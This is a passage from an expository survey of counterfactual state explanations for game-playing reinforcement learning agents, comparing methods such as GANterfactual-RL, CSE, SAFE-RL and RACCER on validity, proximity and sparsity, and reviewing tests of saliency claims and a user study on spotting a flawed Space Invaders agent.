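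A safety tester may also want to test the agent on states unlike anything in training. The agent's response may well be accidental, but if the agent could encounter such a state in use, the response is still worth knowing.

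## Measuring validity, proximity and sparsity, and trading them off

A generated frame can look like the game, obey its rules and still be a bad counterfactual state. The agent may not choose the target action in it, or the frame may differ from the query state far more than necessary. Researchers measure these faults with validity, proximity and sparsity. All three are easy to compute, but the scores depend so much on the set-up that they are hard to compare across papers.

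### The three formulas

For image frames, Huber and colleagues use

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{N_T}{N}, \qquad \text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_1}{255\,S}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_0}{S}$$

*N* is the number of generated frames, and *N_T* is the number for which the agent chooses the target action. *S* is the number of values in a frame, three per pixel in a colour picture. The norm with subscript 1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and the norm with subscript 0 counts the values that changed. An 8-bit value can change by at most 255, so dividing by 255 keeps proximity between 0 and 1. The best score on all three measures is 1.

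The scores have to be read together because a useless generator can get perfect scores on some of these measures. A generator that returns the query state unchanged scores 1 on proximity and sparsity and 0 on validity. A generator that ignores the query state and returns one stored frame stack for each target action scores 1 on validity.

Validity, proximity and sparsity are not enough to identify a good explanation, even together. The one-pixel attack on the Breakout agent is valid, and in a grey frame of 84 by 84 pixels its proximity and sparsity are both at least 0.9998. Such an attack would beat the average scores of every image generator discussed here, so the three measures are useful only for frames that also pass a check for realism.

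### What a proximity of 0.99 means

Take a colour frame of 160 by 160 pixels, which has 76,800 values. A ghost covers 10 by 10 pixels, or 300 values, and erasing it changes each of them by 128 brightness levels. The scores are

$$\text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{300 \times 128}{255 \times 76{,}800} = 0.998, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{300}{76{,}800} = 0.996$$

If the ghost instead stays in place and every value becomes one level brighter, nobody would notice the change. Proximity is 0.996, almost the same as before, but sparsity is 0 because every value has changed.

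A proximity near 0.99 is therefore weak evidence of what happened in the frame. Most of an Atari screen is background that stays the same throughout the game, so even two unrelated moments can have a high proximity. If they differ in 5% of their values by 128 levels each, their proximity is 0.975.

Subtracting the score from 1 and multiplying by 255 gives the average change per value in brightness levels. A proximity of 0.997 means an average change of 0.8 levels, and 0.992 means 2.0 levels. The second frame has changed more than twice as much, although the two scores look nearly identical.

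Sparsity has the opposite weakness, because it counts a pixel that changes by one level the same as a pixel that changes by 200. A generator that redraws the whole frame will get many background pixels slightly wrong, and each of them counts as changed. Ignoring changes below a few levels would fix this, provided the paper states the threshold.

### Scores that run in opposite directions

Papers also differ on whether a high score is good. Gajcin and Dusparic write that they evaluate RACCER with the metrics of Huber and colleagues. They describe sparsity as the number of unmodified features, but their equation counts the modified ones, and lower scores are better in their tables. EARL, the software library that Gajcin and colleagues used for the bike-sharing test, takes its definitions from both papers, although they measure sparsity in opposite directions.

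| Used to evaluate | Better proximity | Sparsity measures | Better sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Higher | Share unchanged | Higher |
| RACCER | Higher | Share changed | Lower |
| SAFE-RL | Lower | Share changed | Lower |
| EARL | Higher | Share changed | Lower |

Research on other kinds of data also defines sparsity in conflicting ways. *FlowCF* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals for tabular data, counts the changed features. *CounterFlowNet* (2026), another tabular method, and the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) count the unchanged ones. A sparsity of 0.2 can thus mean that a fifth of the features changed or that four fifths did. It is safest to find each paper's formula and convert every score to the share of values changed.

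Papers also differ in which counterfactuals they include in their averages. *FlowCF* averages proximity and sparsity only over successful counterfactuals, while Huber and colleagues don't mention leaving out failures. Including failures lets a generator improve its average proximity by barely changing the frames it can't translate. Excluding them limits the average to queries where the method succeeded, which are probably easier. Comparing two methods only on queries where both succeeded would avoid both problems.

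The same choice affects validity. Because RACCER returns only valid states, its validity is always 1.0 and its failures appear as unanswered queries, so validity alone overstates its advantage over GANterfactual-RL. In Frozen Lake, RACCER answered 81% of the queries for the fully trained agent and 43.5% for the barely trained one, while GANterfactual-RL returned a valid state for 46% and 20%, respectively.

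RACCER's states were also closer to the query states, although its search doesn't measure feature similarity. In the dragon game, RACCER changed 11% of the features on average, and the GAN changed 19%. The two or three moves RACCER makes can't change much of a grid, though the result surprised Gajcin and Dusparic.

### GANterfactual-RL and CSE on the same agents

Huber and colleagues tested both methods on three Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents. Each cell lists the GANterfactual-RL score first and the CSE score second. Sparsity is converted to the share of values changed.

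| Agent | Validity | Proximity | Values changed | Seconds per frame |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pacman, blue-ghost | 0.59 / 0.28 | 0.997 / 0.992 | 27% / 67% | 0.011 / 0.085 |
| Pacman, power-pill | 0.49 / 0.20 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 30% / 68% | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| Pacman, fear-ghosts | 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.995 / 0.992 | 55% / 68% | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 3% / 11% | 0.011 / 6.180 |
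| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 4% / 6% | 0.011 / 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL did better on every measure for every agent. CSE's validity is close to chance for all agents except the blue-ghost agent, where it is clearly higher. An agent choosing actions at random would hit the target 20% of the time in Pacman, which has five actions, and 17% of the time in Space Invaders, which has six. The true chance level also depends on the agent, since some agents may favour one action whenever they receive four copies of the same frame.

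CSE might have done better in Pacman with more tuning, because Huber and colleagues used its published software and settings and changed only the size of one latent code to fit their DQN agents. But lack of tuning can't easily explain the Space Invaders results, because CSE's developers had trained those two agents and chosen CSE's settings for them.

In Pacman, a person would notice little of the measured change. For the blue-ghost agent, GANterfactual-RL changed values by about 0.8 levels on average and altered 27% of them, so the altered values changed by only about 3 levels on average. That average includes any ghosts that the generator added or removed, so most of the other changes must have been even smaller. Sparsity in this game seems to measure mainly how exactly the generator copies the maze. In Space Invaders, the altered values changed by about 17 levels on average, probably because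 an almost black background is easier to copy.

### A perfect score from repeated scenes

Samadi and colleagues compared SAFE-RL with both methods in five environments, using agents trained with three algorithms. These are the results for the DQN agents:

| Environment | Validity, CSE | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, SAFE-RL | Pixels changed, CSE | Pixels changed, GANterfactual-RL | Pixels changed, SAFE-RL |
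|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highway | 99.8% | 73.9% | 100% | 99.3% | 79.5% | 57.9% |
| Roundabout | Failed to train | 81.7% | 100% | Failed to train | 100% | 48.5% |
| Pong | 91.8% | 66.3% | 94.3% | 95.6% | 56.8% | 55.9% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 29.6% | 46.0% | 53.1% | 23.9% | 19.8% |
| Ms Pacman | 100% | 37.0% | 41.6% | 90.2% | 73.6% | 55.7% |

CSE, which barely beat chance in the earlier tests, reached 100% in both Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. Samadi and colleagues noticed that its frames in these games repeated the same scenes, which they attribute to overfitting. The repetition resembles mode collapse in GANs, where the generator produces only a few different pictures whatever its input.

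Collapse can produce perfect validity because a generator needs only one successful frame for each action. In CSE, collapse could happen if training removed too much information from the scene code. The generator would then depend almost entirely on the action probabilities and produce nearly the same frame whenever those probabilities were similar. Such a frame might show a situation where the agent moves left, but it wouldn't explain why the agent moved right in the query state.

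The proximity scores hint at the problem. Samadi and colleagues report an average change per pixel of 8.1 for CSE and 0.8 for SAFE-RL in Space Invaders, and of 16.4 and 1.7 in Ms Pacman. They don't state the unit, but if it is brightness levels, CSE's scores correspond to proximities of 0.968 and 0.936 on the scale of Huber and colleagues. Even repeated scenes with little connection to the query state would then score above 0.9.

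A direct test for collapse would compare each generated frame with 100 query states, including its own. A good counterfactual state should nearly always be closest to its own query state. If a generator always produced the same frame, that frame would be closest to the right query state about once in 100 tries.

### Why the two sets of results disagree

GANterfactual-RL also scored very differently in the two papers. Its validity in Space Invaders was 53% to 70% when Huber and colleagues tested it, and 30% to 35% when Samadi and colleagues did. Several differences could have contributed:

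- **Agents.** Samadi and colleagues trained new agents with DQN, PPO and A2C. Some policies change their action more readily than others, so the same generator can succeed more often with one agent than with another.
- **Frame stacks.** Huber and colleagues tested four copies of one generated frame, whereas SAFE-RL generates all four frames.
- **Images.** Huber and colleagues measured changes in cropped colour frames. Samadi and colleagues used Atari images of 84 by 84 pixels, where an object covers far fewer pixels and a small error can erase it.
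- **Settings.** Samadi and colleagues tried several sizes for CSE's codes and kept the configuration with the best results. If "best" mainly meant high validity, this would favour a collapsed generator. For GANterfactual-RL, they used the same settings as for SAFE-RL.
- **Number of actions.** Their Pong agent has three actions. Picking one at random would hit the target a third of the time, so a validity of 66% in Pong is less impressive than the same score in Space Invaders.

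Samadi and colleagues may also have counted successes differently for CSE. They define validity as reaching the target action, but don't explain how they applied this to CSE. They write that CSE's user can't specify the alternative action, although its search takes a target action as input. If they ran CSE without a target and accepted any change of action, its task was much easier than that of the other two methods.

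The comparison between SAFE-RL and GANterfactual-RL within the same experiment is more convincing. SAFE-RL had higher validity and changed fewer pixels in all 15 combinations of agent and environment. The scores are averages over three training runs, but the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. In both papers, the team's own method beat GANterfactual-RL or CSE, so a comparison by a third team would be useful.

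One set of proximity scores looks wrong. In the roundabout, GANterfactual-RL changed 100% of the pixels for the DQN agent, but its average change was only 0.014, about one-sixtieth of SAFE-RL's 0.892. With whole brightness levels, changing every value gives an average of at least 1, so even the slightly brighter frame in the example could not score 0.014. GANterfactual-RL also had a larger perceptual difference (LPIPS), 0.150 compared with 0.017 for SAFE-RL, and the published pictures show faded and displaced cars. These proximity scores are most likely on a different scale from the rest of the table.

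### Larger changes and higher validity

Validity and proximity trade off because some decisions take a larger change to alter than others. Each pair of query state and target action has a smallest realistic change that makes the agent choose the target, and a generator limited to smaller changes fails on that query. Raising the limit can make more queries answerable, but those queries need larger changes.

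A single pair of scores therefore gives one point on a curve. A method with 60% validity and small edits might reach 80% if larger edits were allowed, and plotting validity against the maximum edit size would show whether it does. None of these papers includes such a plot for game frames.

In small worlds, Elashkin and Grumberg's exact search could provide the missing reference point, the distance from the query state to the nearest counterfactual. Researchers could then report a generated state's distance from the query state as a multiple of that distance. In Taxi, the nearest counterfactual to the pickup state is one unit away, so a generated state three units away would have changed three times as much as necessary.

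Tests of SAFE-RL without some of its losses show how training affects the balance between validity, proximity and sparsity. For the DQN agent on the highway, Samadi and colleagues switched on and off the fuse loss, which discourages edits outside the salient areas, and the saliency prediction loss.

| Fuse loss | Prediction loss | Validity | Pixels changed | Average change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
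| Off | Off | 77.4% | 78.2% | 2.27 |
| Off | On | 94.5% | 77.1% | 2.06 |
| On | Off | 81.4% | 55.5% | 1.46 |
| On | On | 100% | 57.9% | 1.56 |

Adding both the fuse loss and the prediction loss raises validity from 77% to 100% and reduces the share of changed pixels from 78% to 58%. Validity and sparsity don't have to conflict while a generator is still making unnecessary changes. A trade-off appears only once the fuse loss has removed many of those changes. Adding the prediction loss to the fuse loss raises validity by 19 percentage points, but the generator then changes slightly more pixels, by slightly larger amounts.

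With both losses off (top row), SAFE-RL still trains on the agent's own responses, yet its validity is only 3.5 percentage points higher than GANterfactual-RL's 73.9%. In this test, training on the agent's responses improved validity little until the generator also had to predict the agent's saliency. The result covers one agent in one environment, so the balance could differ in Atari games.

### Weighted sums

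Most methods combine their aims in a weighted sum, like the losses of the GANs and the total cost in RACCER's tree search, and the weights determine the compromise. *CounterFlowNet* shows this on tabular data. Lowering the weight on plausibility produced counterfactuals that were closer to the original and changed fewer features, but were less plausible. Lowering the weight on proximity worsened proximity, sparsity and plausibility, and only increased the variety of the counterfactuals.

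*Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) may show the effect of weighting validity much more heavily than sparsity and proximity. It gave a reward of 10 for a valid counterfactual, while the sparsity and proximity rewards were both calculated as one minus the corresponding score. Validity was up to 8 percentage points higher than the baseline, but sparsity and proximity were slightly worse on some datasets. The paper suggests the unequal rewards as a reason and leaves the question to later work.

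Scores with equal weights can still differ in importance, because they vary over very different ranges. In the 160 by 160 frame, erasing a ghost lowers proximity by 0.002. A search that weighted proximity and the target action's probability equally would erase up to five ghosts to raise that probability by one percentage point.

Some good compromises can't win under any weights. Suppose a search finds three frames and gives each of them two costs between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

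| Frame | Size of change | Risk of missing the target action |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Frame B changes less than C and is more reliable than A, so a user might well prefer it. With equal weights, however, A and C each total 0.5 and B totals 0.6, where lower is better. Putting more weight on the size of the change lowers A's total, and putting more on reliability lowers C's. As long as the weights add up to 1, B's total stays at 0.6 and either A or C has a lower one.

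### Pareto sets

The alternative, which RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind use, is to keep every state that no other state beats. These states form the Pareto set, which would include all three frames. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) developed such a method for classifiers because the weights in a weighted sum are hard to choose in advance. According to the software description *counterfactuals* (2023), their method uses a modified version of the genetic algorithm NSGA-II to optimise validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility as separate aims. The user can decide afterwards how much each aim matters.

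*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to images. A GAN changes attributes of a picture, for example of a face, and a search balances how plausible the result is, how much of the picture has changed and how much the classifier's output changes. The user gets several pictures that make different trade-offs instead of a single compromise. The same approach could work for game frames if the generator had adjustable inputs for attributes such as a ghost's position, but GANterfactual-RL's generator has no such inputs.

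A Pareto set of counterfactuals needs validity as a hard constraint. Otherwise the unedited query state would always stay in the set, because it has perfect proximity and sparsity and no other state can beat it on every objective. Gajcin and Dusparic make validity a hard constraint in ACTER, which searches for ways to avoid a failure.

Averages can also make a Pareto set look bad. In the highway environment, ACTER found an average of 2.4 sequences per crash, which changed 30% of the actions on average. The alternative methods could change only one action in five, so their score was always 20%. ACTER's average includes sequences that change more actions to gain greater certainty, and users who want the smallest change can ignore those. For those users, it would be fairer to compare the sequence in each set that changes the fewest actions.

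A Pareto set also handles overlapping measures better than a weighted sum does. In the highway environment, where actions are discrete, ACTER's proximity and sparsity both count how many actions changed, and both scores are 0.30. A weighted sum that included both would count the changed actions twice, whereas including both doesn't affect which sequences belong to the Pareto set.

The disadvantage is that someone still has to choose from the set. The evidence so far isn't encouraging for learning the weights from people's preferences instead. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all the examples, neither sparsity nor proximity correlated with the combined rating more strongly than 0.1. The researchers then tried to predict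 the ratings from every combination of seven measures. On average, the linear models did worse than predicting the mean rating every time.

The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, too few to detect moderate correlations reliably within each one. The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, counterfactuals with larger and more numerous changes tended to get lower numerical ratings, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes. But on their scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the correlations would mean that people preferred larger changes. None of the examples came from games, where a person sees a picture rather than a table, so preferences there could differ.

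### Training once or searching every time

Running time adds another trade-off. In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues published a comparison of four methods on 100 states from their bike-sharing system. They used a version of GANterfactual-RL that works on lists of numbers instead of images.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training time in seconds | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
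| Seconds per state | 0.00073 | 191.2 | 34.8 | 70.7 |
| Proximity | 0.5671 | 0.5567 | 0.5666 | 0.5596 |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The GAN takes about 14 hours to train (around 16 according to the text) and then generates a state in less than a millisecond. The searches need no training, but a user waits from 35 seconds to more than three minutes for each answer. For the 100 test states, RACCER-Advance would take about an hour and the tree search a little over five hours, both less than the GAN's training time. The GAN becomes faster overall than the tree search after about 260 states, and faster than RACCER-Advance after about 1,440.

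These break-even points assume the agent stays the same. If it keeps learning, its recorded actions go out of date and the GAN needs new data and more training, whereas a search can use the current policy immediately. But an operator who has to react to a surprising decision may not be able to wait even 35 seconds. Training a GAN overnight could then be worthwhile even for a few questions.

The faster answers are also less reliable. Nearly a fifth of the GAN's states broke a rule of the system. A program can detect and discard these with almost no computation, but the user then gets no answer to those questions. The GAN's states were also harder to compare with the originals because more features differed. On average, the GAN changed about 26 of the system's 38 features, while the tree search changed about 12.

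The text and the table are inconsistent on proximity. According to the text, the RACCER tree search did slightly better than the others, but it has the lowest score in the table, where higher scores are marked as better. The text would be right if lower scores were better, so someone may have mixed up the direction of the measure. This matters little in practice because all four scores are within about 0.01 of each other.

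## Finding out which change altered the action

A counterfactual state can make the agent choose the target action, stay close to the query state and look real, yet still suggest the wrong reason for the agent's choice. In Pong, for example, the game steers the opponent's paddle towards the ball, so the two are almost always at about the same height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation of more than 99%. Suppose an agent moves its paddle down, and a viewer asks what would have made it move up. If the recorded frames for "up" mostly show both the ball and the opponent's paddle higher on the screen, a generator trained on them will probably raise both. The viewer, knowing how people play Pong, would conclude that the agent follows the ball, even if it actually follows the opponent's paddle.

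For many agents this would be wrong. Delfosse and colleagues built an agent whose decisions people can read as a decision tree, and noticed that it compared its own vertical position with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. When they made the opponent invisible but left it in play, the scores of this agent and of ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made a gentler change by freezing the opponent whenever the ball travelled towards the agent. A DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15, while the score of an agent with a different network, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, fell only from 9 to 6. The IMPALA agent therefore seems to rely much less on the opponent's paddle. A generator could still produce the same frame for both agents, with the ball and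 the paddle raised.

Training the generator doesn't separate the two changes. GANterfactual-RL can use any feature that accompanies an action in the recording, and the agent's responses in SAFE-RL only show whether the frame as a whole produces the intended action. The discriminator may even make the problem worse, because it was trained on real frames where the ball and the opponent's paddle are level and can classify a frame as fake if only one of them has moved. A saliency map might not help either. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for their deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a penalty on edits outside the salient areas would have let the generator move all three.

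*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) argues that recorded data alone can't reliably show a feature's effect, so someone has to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. *Explaining in Style* (2021) criticises earlier image generators because their counterfactuals change all the relevant attributes at once.

### Undoing the changes

The remedy is to take the counterfactual state apart:

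1. Give the agent the query state and the counterfactual state, and confirm that it chooses the original action in one and the target action in the other.
2. List the visible changes. Treat everything left over, such as slight differences in colour, as one more change.
3. Undo each change separately, then each pair of changes, and so on, recording the agent's action each time.
4. Keep the smallest set of changes that still produces the target action. If several sets are equally small, keep them all.
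5. Repeat the test on other query states.

Write *s_T* for the query state with only the changes in the set *T* applied. A set is minimal if it produces the target action and no smaller part of it does:

$$\pi(s_T) = a' \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(s_U) \neq a' \;\text{ for every } U \subsetneq T$$

Testing every combination of three changes requires eight states, and testing every combination of ten requires 1,024. Testing only single changes and pairs from those ten requires 55. The agent can respond to that many states almost instantly, so most of the work is making the edits.

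An object that has moved counts as one change, although it alters the picture in two places. If a ghost has moved, for example, undoing the change in only one place would leave two ghosts or none. The simplest way to undo a change in a picture is to copy the relevant patch from the query state in all four frames of the stack. The edge of the patch may influence the agent, so this needs a control like Yang and colleagues' patch on empty road.

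Editing the game's memory avoids such edges because the game draws the frame itself. HackAtari, by Blüml and colleagues, does this for more than 33 Atari games, although someone first has to identify which memory cells control which objects. Memory edits can't reproduce a generator's smears and blurs, so testing those still requires editing pixels.

For image classifiers, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) makes a similar search part of generating the counterfactual. As Olson and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the smallest number of regions to swap with an image from another class, so its output is already a list of separate changes.

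### A frame with three changes

In an invented Pacman frame, the agent goes left at a junction. Given the target action "right", the generator returns a frame in which the agent does go right. A ghost has disappeared from the right-hand corridor, a pill has appeared there, and part of a wall is blurred. Most viewers would probably say the agent was avoiding the ghost. The table shows how four agents might respond to frames with only some of these changes.

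| Changes applied to the query state | Agent that avoids the ghost | Agent that needs both ghost and pill changes | Agent that needs either of them | Agent that reacts to the blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Ghost removed | **Right** | Left | **Right** | Left |
| Pill added | Left | Left | **Right** | Left |
| Wall blurred | Left | Left | Left | **Right** |
| Ghost removed, pill added | Right | **Right** | Right | Left |
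| Ghost removed, wall blurred | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Pill added, wall blurred | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| All three | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The minimal sets are in bold. The first and last rows are the same for all four agents, so validity, proximity and sparsity can't distinguish the agents.

It is sensible for the agent to need both changes, because it has no reason to enter an empty corridor and a pill behind a ghost isn't worth the risk. Applying the changes to the query state one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Undoing them one at a time in the generated frame shows that the ghost and the pill both matter, because the agent goes left again if either the ghost returns or the pill disappears.

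By contrast, the agent that needs only one of the two changes still goes right when either one is undone in the generated frame, so neither seems to matter. Applying the changes one at a time to the original frame shows that either is enough. Saulières describes a method that tests each feature separately while keeping the others fixed. Such a test can miss that an agent needs both changes, or that either is enough, depending on which state it starts from.

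The agent may switch actions only when both changes are made, even if the network simply adds their effects. Suppose the agent values "left" at 10 and "right" at 7, and that removing the ghost and adding the pill each raise the value of "right" by 2. Neither change alone raises "right" above "left", but together they raise it to 11. If the agent's value estimates or action probabilities are available, recording them shows the effect of each change even when the action stays the same.

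When there are two minimal sets, viewers need to see both. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends generating several counterfactuals that together reveal all the relevant features. Druce and colleagues built an interface in 2021 that comes close to this. According to Saulières, it shows several edited versions of the same state, for example with the player in a different position, and what the agent would do in each.

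For the agent that reacts to the blur, the generated frame is valid only because of a drawing error. The frame should be discarded, even though removing a ghost looks like a good explanation.

A result from one query state explains only one decision. Even if removing the ghost alone changes the action in ten out of ten randomly chosen query states, the true share of states where it does so could still be as low as about 74%. Testing many states also helps when partly edited states rarely occur in play, such as a Pong frame with the ball at the top and the opponent's paddle at the bottom. The agent's response to one such frame may be accidental, but if the agent follows the paddle in dozens of them, it has probably learned to do so.

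### Testing claims inside the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used edits of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* to test claims based on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of the three, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Pacman agent had memorised its movements, so they added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent made its usual moves and did not eat the pellet.

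Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which a program can set the position of every object before the game draws the frame. In Breakout, they tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, so the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when it moved. They shifted the bricks sideways, mirrored them, and also moved the ball and paddle to the other side. The highlighting became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and mirroring everything didn't produce a mirrored map. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

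This shows that the map was poor evidence for the claim. The claim could still be true, because Atrey and colleagues measured the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball.

Their second game was Amidar, which resembles Pacman. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. They edited the score in four ways:

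- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and making it count down

All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. The digits therefore did affect its play, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same throughout, so it couldn't show which edits would do the most harm. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The text calls these correlations insignificant for all but one edit, while the appendix shows the reverse, with only the fixed score insignificant. Even the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.)

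Atrey and colleagues also tested whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, as they appeared to do. The most instructive results come from maps made by blurring small regions and measuring how much the agent's output changes. In 1,000 recorded frames, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between salience and distance from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, only one still showed a significant correlation, of −0.13, although there was less data for the other four. One would expect this pattern if something else in the game usually changed along with distance. The pattern appears in the paper's appendix, although the main text reports no correlation for these maps.

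Counterfactual states allow the same kind of test, and make it easier because each one is already tied to an action that the test can check directly. Atrey and colleagues recommend wording each claim so that an experiment could refute it. For the invented Pacman frame, the claim might be that a ghost in the right-hand corridor makes the agent go left. A ghost slightly further along the corridor should then have the same effect, and one in a distant corner should have none. In a symmetrical maze, mirroring every object's position should make the agent go right.

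Even moving a single object can change several things at once. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of teleporting the agent. Moving Pacman changes his distance from every ghost and every pill. Moving one ghost is a better way to test whether Pacman's distance from it matters.

### When an object never changes

People also draw conclusions from what stays the same. In the counterfactual states for a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship, the ship never moved. Huber and colleagues write that such an unchanged object is clearly irrelevant to the agent, but that holds only if the generator would have changed the object had it mattered.

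The shields in Space Invaders always stand in the same places, so a generator trained on recorded play would not learn to move them. When Blüml and colleagues shifted the shields by three pixels, a DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 475, while a PPO agent's fell from 1,406 to 1,158, a drop that may be due to chance. An object's position can therefore greatly affect one agent's score and have little effect on another's, even when the generator's counterfactual states never change it.

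Even the DQN agent's collapse doesn't prove that it looks at the shields. Olson and colleagues hid the shields from an agent during training, and hiding them made no difference because the agent learned where they were. An agent like that would also do worse if the shields moved, since it would take cover in the wrong place.

To tell these cases apart, one can shift the shields in a single frame stack and compare the agent's action probabilities before and after. If the shields don't appear in the network's input, shifting them won't change that input, so the probabilities will be exactly the same. If they do appear but hardly affect the network's output, the probabilities will usually differ very slightly. The same test works for the ship.

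An object may also stay unchanged in every example simply because the viewer has seen too few. If ghosts are the easiest thing to change in a quarter of all situations, the counterfactuals for five randomly chosen query states would all leave the ghosts unchanged about 24% of the time, even though ghosts affect the agent's choice of action.

A generator might also make the opposite mistake and move the ship for an agent that can't see it. The agent's earlier actions determine where the ship is, so the ship's position can still correlate with the agent's next action.

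Saliency maps can also suggest that an agent ignores something. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports that as the ball approached, a Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". The paper attributes this to the predictable movement of the ball and the opponent. But the map was made by blurring one small region at a time. If the agent could get the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, blurring only one would have little effect, as with the Pacman agent that needed only one of two changes. Blurring both at once would show whether the agent really ignored them.

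## Testing whether the states help people understand an agent

Few researchers have shown counterfactual states to people and measured what they learned. Saulières reviewed 54 works that explain single actions, and only five of the methods use counterfactual states. Experiments with people are scarce across the field. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a user study.

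### Finding the agent that can't see its ship

Olson and colleagues tested whether people without machine learning expertise could use CSE's frames to catch a faulty agent before anyone relied on it. They needed a flaw that people wouldn't notice just by watching the agent play, and finding one took several attempts. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half. One that couldn't see shots stayed under the shields for most of the game, and one that couldn't see enemies never learned to play well. They finally hid the agent's own ship from it, and this agent scored about as well as the normal one.

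Of the 60 participants, 30 saw CSE's frames and 30 saw the closest stored frames from a recording. They all played Space Invaders for five minutes, watched each agent play a full game, and said which agent they thought had a malfunction and which of four objects it couldn't see. After a tutorial, they studied 20 query states, ten per agent, each paired with a counterfactual state, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to in each one. They then saw a chart of their ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

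| | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CSE frames, before | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| CSE frames, after | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Stored frames, before | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Stored frames, after | 14 | 9 | 7 |

The share of people who picked the right agent rose from 57% to 90% with CSE's frames but fell from 63% to 47% with stored frames. In the CSE group, 60% also named the ship as the object the agent couldn't see, compared with 17% in the stored-frame group.

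Random guessing would get both the agent and the object right 12.5% of the time, but nobody in either group did so after watching the videos. People probably found it hard to believe that an agent could play well without seeing its own ship. If so, 12.5% is too high a baseline, and the 60% is more impressive than a comparison with chance suggests.

Olson and colleagues also report that both kinds of frame significantly helped people identify the flawed agent, with p = 0.0011 for CSE and p = 0.0009 for the stored frames. Their own table contradicts the claim about stored frames, since five fewer people were right afterwards. The p-value apparently comes from a chi-square test that treats the "before" counts as the expected values:

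$$\chi^2 = \frac{(14-19)^2}{19} + \frac{(9-9)^2}{9} + \frac{(7-2)^2}{2} = 13.8$$

The rise in "can't tell" answers from 2 to 7 contributes 12.5 of the test statistic of 13.8. The test therefore shows that the answers changed, mostly because more people became unsure. Elsewhere, Olson and colleagues report p = 0.14 for the fall in correct answers and describe the stored frames as confusing.

Since the same people answered twice, a better test would count how many switched to the right answer and how many switched away from it. The published totals don't include these counts, but they do put bounds on the test's p-value. For CSE it must lie between 0.002 and 0.02, so the improvement is statistically significant. For the stored frames it is at least 0.06, so the decline may be due to chance. These results are too weak to support Olson and colleagues' conclusion that giving no explanation is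 better than giving a bad one.

No group answered twice without seeing explanations, so the CSE group may have improved partly because it had more time to think. That is probably not the only reason, since the stored-frame group had the same extra time and didn't improve. The CSE group gave 27 correct final answers and the stored-frame group gave 14, a difference with a p-value of about 0.0006.

That is good evidence that CSE's frames work better than stored frames for this flaw. But it covers only one pair of agents and one set of 20 query states. The participants also knew that one of the two agents was faulty, which someone checking a new agent wouldn't know.

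### Why a strategy is harder to recognise than a blind spot

In CSE's frames for the flawed agent, the ship never moves while other objects change. Viewers only have to notice this, and every further frame confirms it. They can see it whichever enemy disappears, even if the disappearance wouldn't change the agent's action. CSE's frames rarely made this agent choose the target action, yet 18 of 30 people reached the right diagnosis after seeing them.

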